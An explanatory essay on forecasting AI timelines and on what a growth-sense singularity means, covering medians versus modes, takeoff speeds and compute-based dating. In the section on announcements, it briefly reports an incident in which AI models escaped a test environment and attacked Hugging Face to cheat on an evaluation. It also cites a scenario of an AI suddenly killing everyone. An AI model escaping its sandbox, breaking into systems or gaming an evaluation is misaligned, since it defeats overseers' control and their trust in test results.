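# What "breaking all the charts" means for a singularity driven by superintelligence, and how forecasters argue that it could come within ten years

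## Background: how a forecast puts a date on advanced AI

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes so fast that past experience is no longer a guide to the future. The word has several meanings. In the growth sense, a singularity is a rise in economic growth or invention so far above the historical record that the old charts no longer fit it, whatever the cause. Most people who expect one within decades expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause it, so dating a singularity starts with estimating when AI will reach a defined milestone. Forecasters call this estimate a timeline, and it is best given as a probability for each year.

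### The milestones

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. A single system that could debug a company's payroll software and also plan a clinical trial, each as well as a competent professional, would be a candidate. Some forecasters define AGI more strictly than others. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reported that Hassabis, a founder of the laboratory Google DeepMind, means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes regular timelines, reserves the term in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

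Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, from chemistry to law. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess.

Recursive self-improvement is AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build even better AI. The first step of this process is already visible. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, estimated in August 2026 that AI roughly doubles the speed of software engineers at the leading AI companies. Faster engineers can finish the next system sooner, and that system can help them more. If this process makes AI's abilities grow very rapidly, the result is called an intelligence explosion.

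Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence. Some writers use the word for the period between superintelligence and its full effects on the world, so a prediction of "fast takeoff" is ambiguous unless the forecaster says which events mark the start and end.

None of these thresholds is sharp. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can see that their path enters the cloud and comes out above it, but the mist thickens so slowly as they climb that they can't tell exactly when they enter it. In March 2026, Ord thought it was already debatable whether the best AI systems had entered the cloud. So two people can agree on everything AI will be able to do in 2028 and still give different years for AGI.

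### Why a timeline is a spread of years

Nobody knows when the milestone will arrive, so a careful forecaster spreads 100 percentage points over all the years in which it might. Here is an invented forecast for AGI, dated the end of 2026.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance that AGI has arrived by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 8% | 12% |
| 2029 | 12% | 24% |
| 2030 | 14% | 38% |
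| 2031 | 11% | 49% |
| 2032 | 9% | 58% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% (5% a year) | 78% |
| 2037–2050 | 12% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2030. The median, the year in which the running total passes 50%, is 2032. The total passes 10% in 2028. The headlines "AGI could arrive by 2028", "AGI most likely in 2030", "Even odds of AGI by 2032" and "Experts see three-in-four chance that AGI is more than three years away" would all be accurate.

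The forecast's tail is the long run of small chances at the late end. It exists partly because AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but can be late by any amount. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project adds that both compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run AI) and the number of human researchers will probably grow more slowly later on, which spreads the remaining chance over more years. The tail is also why forecasters quote medians and seldom averages, since there is no average arrival date if AGI might never arrive.

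A forecaster's median can also move even if their views don't change. Suppose that 2030 ends without AGI and the invented forecaster has learned nothing else. The forecaster removes the 38 percentage points assigned to the years up to 2030 and scales the remaining 62 up to 100, which moves the median from 2032 to 2035. Someone who compared the two medians would suspect that the forecaster had lost confidence, but the date moved only because those years passed without AGI.

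Real forecasts have this shape. In the version of Kokotajlo's forecast that Ord discusses in the Forethought essay, the most likely year for AI that matches top experts was 2028, but the chance of its arrival by then was only 27%. The probability reached 10% in 2027, 50% (the median) in 2030, and 90% sometime after 2050. Ord objects that almost anyone would take "four years", the time to the median, to mean "between three and five years", and that most people treat a named year as the point when they may start complaining that nothing has happened. Ord also suspects that much of the disagreement over short and long timelines comes from people describing different parts of the same curve. A single forecast can support both the claim that the world could change within a few years and the claim that ten or twenty years is more likely.

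The best-documented example of this confusion involves *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, in which an intelligence explosion begins in 2027. Co-author Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that 2027 was the year Kokotajlo thought most likely, but that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and other team members had even later medians. Another co-author, Eli Lifland, drew the distinction less firmly in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk. He said that the team had tried to write down what it thought most likely, and that one could debate whether that meant the median or the mode.

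The distinction mattered nine months later, in January 2026, when newspapers including the *Guardian* and the *Independent* ran stories about an expert pushing back the date. Kokotajlo's median for AGI then stood at December 2030. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project objected that reporters had compared an old most likely year with a newer median-type figure. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a real delay but about a year shorter than the one a reader would get by starting from 2027. Some reporters had also copied a date that the group's online model produced with every input set to its median value. Such a date can differ noticeably from the median of many simulated runs. The inputs were also Lifland's, but the newspapers attributed the result to Kokotajlo.

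Dates like these quickly become outdated. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for a nearer milestone, the "Automated Coder", from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches that milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August 2026 the group clarified that its dates assume development at the fastest technically feasible pace, with no government slowing it. A forecaster who allowed for such a slowdown would give later dates based on the same evidence.

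### How the singularity came to have a date

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technological change did not include a predicted date. It appears in the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 obituary of his friend John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology and ways of living were changing faster and faster, and this acceleration seemed to lead towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The wording is Ulam's paraphrase. The passage comes directly after a remark by von Neumann that people might lose interest in abstract science in future, and it does not mention intelligent machines.

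In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. "Unquestionably" is too strong, because better designers also face harder design problems. If the difficulty rises faster than the ability, each machine improves on the last by less and less, and there is no explosion. Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which a forecaster today would call a median before 2001.

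The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge put a date on the idea at a NASA-sponsored symposium. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Vinge knew that enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for about thirty years, so he added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He did not give a probability for that range.

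Vinge's main evidence was the steady improvement of computer hardware, but he acknowledged that the computing power needed to match a human brain was poorly known. At a workshop in 1992, most participants accepted an estimate that hardware would reach that level in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority believed that the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Others conjectured that single neurons do far more computing than most people supposed, in which case the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge conceded that if this last group was right, the singularity might never come.

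The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the most quoted forecast. In a 2005 book, he predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. He reaffirmed in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) that events were on schedule. He uses "the Singularity" to mean people merging with AI and multiplying their own intelligence. He treats the word as a metaphor and does not expect any rate of change to become infinite.

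AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation behind Kurzweil's date of 2045. Kurzweil reckoned that in the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second. The world would be spending about $10¹² a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines would together perform at least 10²⁶ calculations per second. He put the capacity of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ as well, so by his figures the computers built in a single year in the early 2030s would match the capacity of all humanity.

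Kurzweil nevertheless did not call that the Singularity, because he thought it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. He put the Singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and a year's new machines to be a billion times as powerful as all human brains combined. AI Impacts found no clear reason why a billionfold excess should cause a profound disruption when parity would not, and suggested that the date made more sense as an upper bound, by which something disruptive should already have happened. It also found no estimate, in years, of how fast the necessary software would arrive. The objection about parity is serious because more than a decade of Kurzweil's forecast depends on how much computing power is judged transformative, which hardware trends cannot settle.

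### The date of the AI and the delay after it

Every forecast of an AI-driven singularity combines a date for very capable AI with a delay before that AI produces change large enough to break the historical record, even if the forecaster doesn't spell out both. Kurzweil, for example, dates the AI to 2029 and the singularity to 2045. The delay occurs because laboratories have to run experiments, firms have to build things, and the technology has to spread into ordinary use. If the AI arrives in year *T* and the delay lasts *D* years, the singularity comes in year *T* + *D*. Both quantities are uncertain, and evidence about one may be little help in estimating the other.

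Forecasters differ widely about *D*. Vinge supposed that humanity would already be in a new era "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first superhuman intelligence. Kurzweil left sixteen years between human-level AI and the Singularity. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, expects both the AI and the change that follows it to come more slowly. Ord quotes Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work as 2045. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil's median for the United States economy growing by more than 5% a year was 2055 to 2060. Erdil gave the two figures on separate occasions, so the gap between them is only a rough estimate of the delay. Growth of 5% is also far below explosive growth, which usually means world output growing by about 30% a year or more.

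The delay between AGI and record-breaking change can matter as much as the date AGI arrives. In the invented forecast in the table, the chance of record-breaking change by the end of 2036, ten years after the forecast, is 78% if change follows AGI at once. With a delay of five years, AGI has to arrive by the end of 2031, and the chance falls to 49%. With a delay of eight years, AGI has to arrive by the end of 2028, and the chance falls to 12%. People who agree completely on an AGI timeline can therefore differ more than sixfold on how likely a singularity is within the decade.

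Press reports often leave out the second step, from AGI to superintelligence. The research firm AIMultiple gathered 15 surveys and prediction markets, covering 8,590 people, and presented the result as the expected year of "the singularity". Its own summary of the larger surveys gives a 50% chance of AGI somewhere between 2040 and 2061, with superintelligence following, in some estimates, within a few decades. Using the same label for AGI and the singularity leaves out the time between them. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* covered the firm's analysis and put the earliest date in its headline. The line below the headline called the same event "the AI singularity" and placed it before 2040. In January 2026, Popular Mechanics' *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 3 Months, Scientists Suggest* reported on a review of such surveys.

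A milder form of the habit has continued since those three months. After AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) asked whether the singularity had arrived. It concluded that a "post-human Singularity" had not yet come, because human researchers still set the agenda and have to make sense of the results, but that a threshold had clearly been crossed. The proof is strong evidence about the first step, how capable AI has become, and it may mark a break in the record of mathematics. Whether output and invention across the whole economy have departed from their past trends has to be measured separately.

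## What "breaking all the charts" means

"Breaking all the charts" informally describes the growth sense of the singularity. The word "singularity" has at least three other common senses, and people often switch between them in the middle of an argument. A predicted date for one may be only weak evidence about when the others would happen.

### Four senses of one word

The intelligence explosion is perhaps the best-known version of the singularity. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) collects estimates of how far it would take AI beyond human intelligence. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set the minimum at 100 to 1,000 times the human level. The philosopher David Chalmers considered a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

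A singularity can also mean a horizon beyond which prediction fails. The writer Kevin Kelly explained this image in the 2006 Technium essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*. An object falls steadily towards a black hole, but once it crosses a certain boundary, nobody outside can learn what becomes of it. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, endorsed the image and added that seeing past the horizon is difficult, though people can still use their intelligence to infer something about the other side. Where the horizon lies depends on who is looking, since a chip designer may see further ahead than a newspaper reader. No instrument can register the day prediction fails.

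In mathematics, a curve has a singularity at a certain date if it rises to infinity as that date approaches. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* says Vinge borrowed this meaning. Kelly and Kurzweil instead explain the word by referring to black holes.

In the growth sense, breaking the charts requires neither infinity nor a horizon. World output was $74 trillion in 2019, twice as much as in 2000, according to an essay by David Roodman for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Early doublings must have taken millennia, so today's economy has already broken the chart of medieval output. Anyone making a claim in the growth sense therefore has to specify which chart they mean. In this debate it is usually the chart of the industrial era, in which world output has taken decades to double.

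These events could happen separately. An AI company could have an intelligence explosion on its own computers while slow construction, regulation and cautious customers keep world output close to its trend. Output could soar without an intelligence explosion if companies ran enormous numbers of moderately capable AIs. A war can make the next five years unpredictable even if AI plays no part.

Thorstad uses a three-part test from Amnon Eden and co-authors to define a singularity claim. The claim must specify a quantity, say that its growth will accelerate, and say that the acceleration will lead to a break in human history. In the intelligence explosion, as Thorstad describes it, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving machines, the acceleration is a long period of exponential or even faster growth, and the break comes when machines far more intelligent than people determine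 the world's fate.

In the growth sense, the charts show world output per year, or the rate of useful invention. Growth accelerates so that the doubling time falls from about twenty years to a few years or less. It breaks the charts when it stays outside the range recorded in the industrial era for several years in a row.

The main advantage of this version is that statisticians already estimate world output every year. Intelligence has no agreed unit, and Thorstad asks what it could mean to say that machine intelligence has grown 33-million-fold in fifty years. Invention is harder to measure than output but easier than intelligence. A flood of trivial patents would break a chart of patents without changing much else, so a forecaster who relies on invention has to say which inventions count. Thorstad also distinguishes economic claims from the hypothesis he attacks. He calls them weaker and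 highly contentious, but thinks they deserve serious consideration.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Let *A* be any measured quantity, such as world output per year. Its growth is exponential if the amount it gains per year is proportional to its size:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*, which gives *A*(*t*) = *A*₀ × e^(*kt*)

Here *A*₀ is the starting value, *t* is the time in years and *k* is a constant. The quantity has a constant doubling time of 0.69/*k* years. Reaching infinity would take infinitely many doublings, and therefore forever, so an exponential curve has a finite value on every date.

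Growth is hyperbolic if doubling *A* more than doubles its yearly gain:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r* with *r* greater than 1, which gives *A*(*t*) = *A*₀ / (1 − *t*/*S*)^(1/(*r* − 1))

The date *S* equals 1 / ((*r* − 1) × *k* × *A*₀^(*r* − 1)), which is a finite number of years. As *t* approaches *S*, the denominator in the formula for *A* shrinks to zero and *A* rises without limit. The curve approaches but never touches the vertical line at *S*, which is called a vertical asymptote.

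The invented example below shows the difference. Both quantities start at 1 and first double after ten years, and the hyperbolic one has *r* = 2.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 3.97 | 200 |
| 20 | 4 | no finite value |

Each hyperbolic doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 10 years, the next takes 5, then 2.5, and so on, so any number of doublings fits within 20 years. After the first 10 years, an observer with only the two end points could not tell this curve from an exponential one that doubles every 10 years.

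Thorstad cites a much faster example by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In Bostrom's model, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

People can use such a model without believing that a real quantity will become infinite, and in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. Something missing from the equation, such as a physical limit, must slow the growth before the date *S*. Ord also shows that some curves grow faster than any exponential but have no vertical asymptote, so growth can be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity in the mathematical sense.

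World population is a real example. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and economic models suggest that the growth was exponential or even hyperbolic for much of the century. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola that matched past growth well but was useless as a forecast, because it reached an infinite population in 2026. Thorstad quotes a later United Nations projection that population will instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

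### Thresholds on one scale

The growth sense has to be defined by a number, and forecasters have proposed several, some as yearly growth rates and others as doubling times. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, its doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*). Output doubles in about 23 years at 3% growth a year, roughly the recent rate for the world, and in about 2.6 years at 30%.

Others measure technology instead of output. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposes taking the average pace of progress over the past twenty years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, and counting how many years of progress at that pace happen in one calendar year. By this measure, "a century of technology in a decade" means ten years of progress per year, and "a century in a year" means a hundred.

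The same count works for output, with 3% growth as the ordinary year. It puts all the thresholds on one scale.

| Threshold | Growth of output per year | Doubling time | Ordinary years per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent world growth | 3% | 23 years | 1 |
| Erdil's milestone for the United States | 5% | 14 years | 1.7 |
| Output doubles in four years | 19% | 4 years | 6 |
| Explosive growth | 30% | 2.6 years | 9 |
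| A century of technology in a decade | – | – | 10 |
| Output doubles in one year | 100% | 1 year | 23 |
| A century of technology in a year | – | – | 100 |

The figure for explosive growth is nine rather than ten because growth compounds, so nine years at 3% add up to about 30%. The gaps between the rows are large. A forecaster who expects 5% growth and one who expects the economy to double every year may both write that AI will "transform the economy", although the second expects change about fourteen times as fast.

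The two technology rows have no growth rate because invention can advance without a matching rise in output. A laboratory might produce the battery designs of 2080 long before any factory can make them. If output kept pace with a century of technological progress in a decade, it would grow by about 34% a year.

A usable threshold also needs to specify a place and a duration. The thresholds refer to the whole world because one country can grow quickly without world growth leaving its historical range. A small country can grow by 30% in a year after it discovers oil, and a poor country can grow quickly for decades by adopting machines that already exist elsewhere. A careful forecaster also requires growth to stay above the threshold for some years, since one year of rapid growth may only be a recovery from a slump.

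Under explosive growth, the economy would grow as much in one four-year government term as it ordinarily does in about 35 years. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues on similar grounds that the world would have to deal with new problems much faster than its institutions can deliberate.

### A "slow takeoff" also breaks the charts

The table's rows for four-year and one-year doublings come from a test that AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*. "Takeoff" here means the passage from ordinary growth to a doubling within a year, so it includes AI's effects on the world as well as its abilities. Christiano defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling.

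The word "slow" misleads many readers. Suppose output grows by 3% in one year and the growth rate then doubles annually, to 6%, 12%, 24%, 48%, 96% and 192%. Over the four years from 6% to 48%, output multiplies by 1.06 × 1.12 × 1.24 × 1.48, or about 2.2. This is a slow takeoff because the four-year doubling ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Yet the world goes from an ordinary year to one in which output almost triples in only six years. Both doublings in Christiano's test are far faster than anything in the industrial record. A slow takeoff differs from a fast one in how much warning people would get, and it has a larger effect on the world before superintelligence arrives.

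Cotra makes the same point about technology. She imagines that AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers by the middle of 2028, and compares views of what would follow. On the fast view, AI improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes, and the resulting superintelligence then takes only months, weeks or days to produce inventions that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI cannot improve very fast until machines also do the physical work, including making chips. That takes longer and the changes are visible along the way, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who are relaxed about AI expect neither, and think that automated science would speed up research modestly or just keep it from slowing down.

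Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that superintelligence could destroy humanity, rejects the slow picture. When he and Christiano debated the test in 2021, Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He argued that weaker AI would barely raise world output, since designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval still takes months. He also denied that a nearly complete technology must have nearly the full effect. He said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech" but far less than 10% of humanity's impact on the environment.

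If Yudkowsky is right, output statistics would give no warning, because growth would look normal until everyone was dead. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Growth data is much more useful for forecasting the slower takeoff he considered more likely.

### Growth without rapid self-improvement

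A singularity in the growth sense does not require an AI that quickly rewrites itself. Raising and educating one scientist takes more than twenty years, but a trained AI is a file, and its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow. The forum post *hyperbolic takeoff* points out that a billion dollars spent on computing would speed up a typical AI system enormously, but could not make the mathematician Terence Tao's brain run twice as fast.

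Suppose the world has 10 million human researchers, and somebody builds an AI that is exactly as good as the average one and never improves. If companies run 100 million copies, the research workforce grows elevenfold. Discoveries would grow by less, because many of the copies would duplicate each other's work. If discoveries rise with the square root of the workforce, research would go about 3.3 times as fast. To reach ten times the old pace, or a century of technology in a decade, the companies would need 990 million copies, which would require more chips and electricity but not a more intelligent AI.

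The number of copies in this example is within the range forecasters discuss. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* envisages hundreds of millions of human-level AIs working on AI research alone, and expects them to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. The essay then predicts an intelligence explosion, but the copies would add labour even without one. Ord observes that some recent models of self-improvement are really models of a "labour explosion", because they describe growth in the number of AI workers each chip can support.

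*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues, by contrast, that a large but finite number of human-level AIs at workstations would produce progress, "but probably not a singularity". A fixed number of copies would indeed give a one-off increase in the pace of research, and the increase might fade as the easier discoveries ran out. Thorstad gives figures on how quickly that can happen. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty new drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold.

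Chips nevertheless kept improving at their usual exponential rate during those years, because companies put in more people and money. This record supports both sides, since additional researchers can offset the growing difficulty of research, but here an enormous increase only kept progress steady. Breaking the charts would require the AI workforce to keep growing faster than problems get harder. This could happen even if the AI itself improves slowly, provided that part of what the copies produce pays for more chips, power and copies. Whether that would work depends on factories, energy and the jobs that AI still cannot do.

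### Is steady growth an acceleration?

Thorstad objects that exponential growth is not accelerating growth in the usual sense. Economists measure growth as a percentage, and an exponential quantity grows by the same percentage every year, though the absolute gain increases. Exponential growth can also be slower than it sounds. At 2% a year, a quantity takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even one that doubles every two years takes twenty years.

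This objection is a good one against some arguments. Computing power per dollar has grown exponentially for decades, but a quantity that stays on its trend line has not broken its chart, however steep the line is. Anyone who cites such a trend as proof that a singularity is approaching has left out the second part of the three-part test.

The objection is weaker against the growth sense, which is about a change from one growth rate to another. If world growth rises from 3% to 30% and then stays there, it ends up as a steady exponential, but the rise itself is an acceleration by Thorstad's own measure. Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* describes how this looks on a logarithmic chart, where equal steps up the page multiply the quantity by equal amounts. Exponential growth is a straight line on such a chart. To get from a shallow line to a steep one, the curve has to bend upwards,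 and along the bend it grows faster than any single exponential. The steady growth that follows would also be extraordinary, since ten years at 3% raise output by about a third, while ten years at 30% multiply it by almost fourteen.

Thorstad adds that fast growth often slows, as population growth did, and that believers in an intelligence explosion have to show that it would continue while intelligence increased by many orders of magnitude. The growth sense is easier to defend. Ten years at 30% are fewer than four doublings, so growth could level off well short of a thousandfold increase and still have far exceeded the industrial record. But world output has never grown by 30% in a year, so Thorstad's maxim that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence applies here as well.

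### Charts that always look vertical

Kelly objects that the steep rise in these charts appears wherever the data stop. On ordinary axes, an exponential looks flat for most of its length and then shoots upwards near the right-hand edge. If a quantity doubles ten times, the last doubling fills half the height of the chart, whichever year it happens in. After a few more doublings, the part that looked vertical looks flat on the extended chart. Kelly concluded that the singularity "is always near", and that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same alarming curve in 1800.

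One chart Kelly criticized was Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity", which plotted major events in evolution and technology but stopped about thirty years before his critique. When the journalist Kevin Drum extended its straight line to the present, the chart seemed to show the singularity happening at that moment. The horizontal axis gave the time before the present on a logarithmic scale, so the line would slope towards the present no matter when somebody drew it.

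In reply, Kurzweil agreed that nobody can validly extend a line on that kind of chart and said that it was only meant to show past acceleration. He also agreed that an exponential has the same shape everywhere, but argued that the level changes. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later, growth from 10 million to 80 million along the same curve transformed daily life. The example shows that smooth growth can have sudden effects, but not at what level they will occur, so a forecaster who relies on this reply has to defend a threshold separately.

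Another answer to Kelly, in the growth sense, is that a doubling time doesn't depend on a chart's axes. World output doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth and in 2.6 years at 30%, and a logarithmic chart shows the change from one rate to the other as a bend, wherever the chart ends. A commenter in an online discussion of *The Singularity Is Always Near* added that Kelly had assumed exponential growth, while growth in both mathematical models of the singularity and the long history of the economy is faster than exponential. Roodman's essay supports the claim about history: on average, the larger the world economy has become, the faster it has doubled.

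In 2026, a reader of Kelly's reposted essay objected that a singularity was about new forms of organisation, not rates of change. Kelly replied that he had conflated an abrupt transition with the intelligence explosion that might cause it, and that such a transition could come "any day now". But his warning about steep-looking curves still applies to anyone who judges by eye. The neuroscientist Anil Seth repeated it in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*: from any point on an exponential, the future looks impossibly steep and the past looks flat, so feeling that we are at a turning point is poor evidence that we are.

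### Announcements that the singularity has begun

Seth was answering a series of statements by the heads of AI companies. In June 2025, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He also acknowledged that people still died of disease and that robots were not yet walking the streets. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, noted that Altman was talking about researchers who use AI to build better AI, which Altman called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Altman wrote that scientists were already reporting that AI made them two or three times as productive, and that progress would speed up further if they could do a decade's research in a year or a month. A decade's progress in a year would pass the explosive-growth row on the common scale if it held for technology as a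 whole, but Altman presented it as a possibility.

AI leaders made bolder claims in 2026. "We are now, like, in the singularity," Altman said on a podcast in July. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, had replied "We are in the Singularity" when somebody posted about what AI had lately done. The post mentioned an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious and placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) collected the three statements and defined the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution.

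That is the intelligence explosion, or its beginning. The evidence in these reports is that AI has solved mathematical problems, helped to build AI, and broken into real systems. This shows what AI can do, but it doesn't measure world output. Axios cautioned that even a rapid explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life, because companies have to redesign their work and people have to decide when to trust the systems. The three men could therefore be right about AI even if growth in world output remains within its historical range.

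Their critics have mostly used "singularity" in still other senses. Brian Jackson, a research director at the firm Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself, which the models in the Hugging Face attack did not do. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, took the word to mean a step beyond AGI in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He listed ten tasks that an AI as good as the best humans should manage, including Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, and counted no more than two that current systems could do. A different count would still not settle whether growth has departed from its historical record.

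On 6 December 2026, Altman said on another podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", less than five months after he had said that it was in one (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' is near*). If the singularity were defined by a threshold such as 30% growth, one of the two statements would have to be wrong, but Sanders pointed out that it has no agreed measurable threshold. Altman's explanation fits the horizon sense best. He said that once models become much smarter than people, it is hard to have a strong intuition about what they can do and how quickly.

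## From growth in computing power to a date

The oldest way to date human-level AI takes two estimates and a division. A forecaster estimates how much computing human-level AI would need and how fast the computing available to developers is growing, then works out the year in which the two lines cross. If the requirement is *G* times the present supply, and the supply multiplies by *g* every year, the wait in years is

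*T* = log *G* / log *g*

Suppose the largest training run at the start of 2027 uses 10²⁷ FLOP and human-level AI would need 10³³, a million times as much. (A FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication.) If the computing used in the largest run grows 12-fold a year, it reaches that level in about 5.6 years, in mid-2032. If it grows threefold a year, it takes about 12.6 years, until 2039. This calculation requires no theory of how intelligence works, so the date depends on the estimates of how much computing human-level AI needs and how fast the supply grows.

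### From brains to training runs

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early forecast this way in *Mind Children* (1988). He worked out how much calculation would reproduce what the retina does, scaled that up to a whole brain, and extended the trend in computer prices to predict that a machine of that power would become affordable in the 2020s. Vinge cited the estimate in 1993, and Kurzweil's calculation for 2045 also compares computers with brains.

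Moravec and Kurzweil compared computers with brains by speed, in calculations per second. But a computer as fast as a brain must still learn before it can do anything intelligent, and learning takes a lot of calculation. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, therefore estimated the total FLOP needed to train a "transformative" AI, meaning one that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her report is known as "biological anchors" because each estimate starts from a quantity in biology. Epoch AI counts six anchors, three of which are versions of the same idea.

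| Anchor | Calculation assumed necessary to train the AI |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a human brain performs from birth to the age of 32 |
| Neural network (short, medium and long horizon) | What it would take to train a network with the brain's processing power, judging by how training needs grow with a network's size |
| Genome | What it would take to train a network with the brain's processing power but only as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes |
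| Evolution | What all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons |

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to reproduce. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses an estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second for the brain. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at that rate a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations as it matures. Cotra's median for this anchor was much higher, about 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, to allow for machines that learn less efficiently than people.

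The horizon in the neural-network anchors is the amount of experience needed to judge whether a change to a system has improved it. A change to a program that predicts the next word can be judged at once, but a change to one that is learning to run a company might take a year of experience to judge, or about 30 million seconds.

Cotra gave the six anchors a combined weight of 90% and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low. She then projected the price of computing, how much a developer would be willing to spend, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computing needed. This gave a median date in the early 2050s. By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040.

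### What was wrong with the 2050s date

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Scott Alexander concluded that Cotra's forecast had been right about the hard part, which was that AI would improve mainly because developers used more compute, and that better algorithms would act like a multiplier on that compute. But the forecast's growth rates were too low. Cotra's figures implied that effective compute, the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency, would grow 3.6-fold a year. According to data from Epoch AI, it actually grew 10.7-fold a year, with compute growing 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3.0-fold.

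Cotra was close on spending and chip prices. She badly underestimated algorithmic progress, putting it at about 30% a year when the actual rate was 200%. She also made a smaller error by not accounting for training runs getting longer. Both errors made her forecast date too late.

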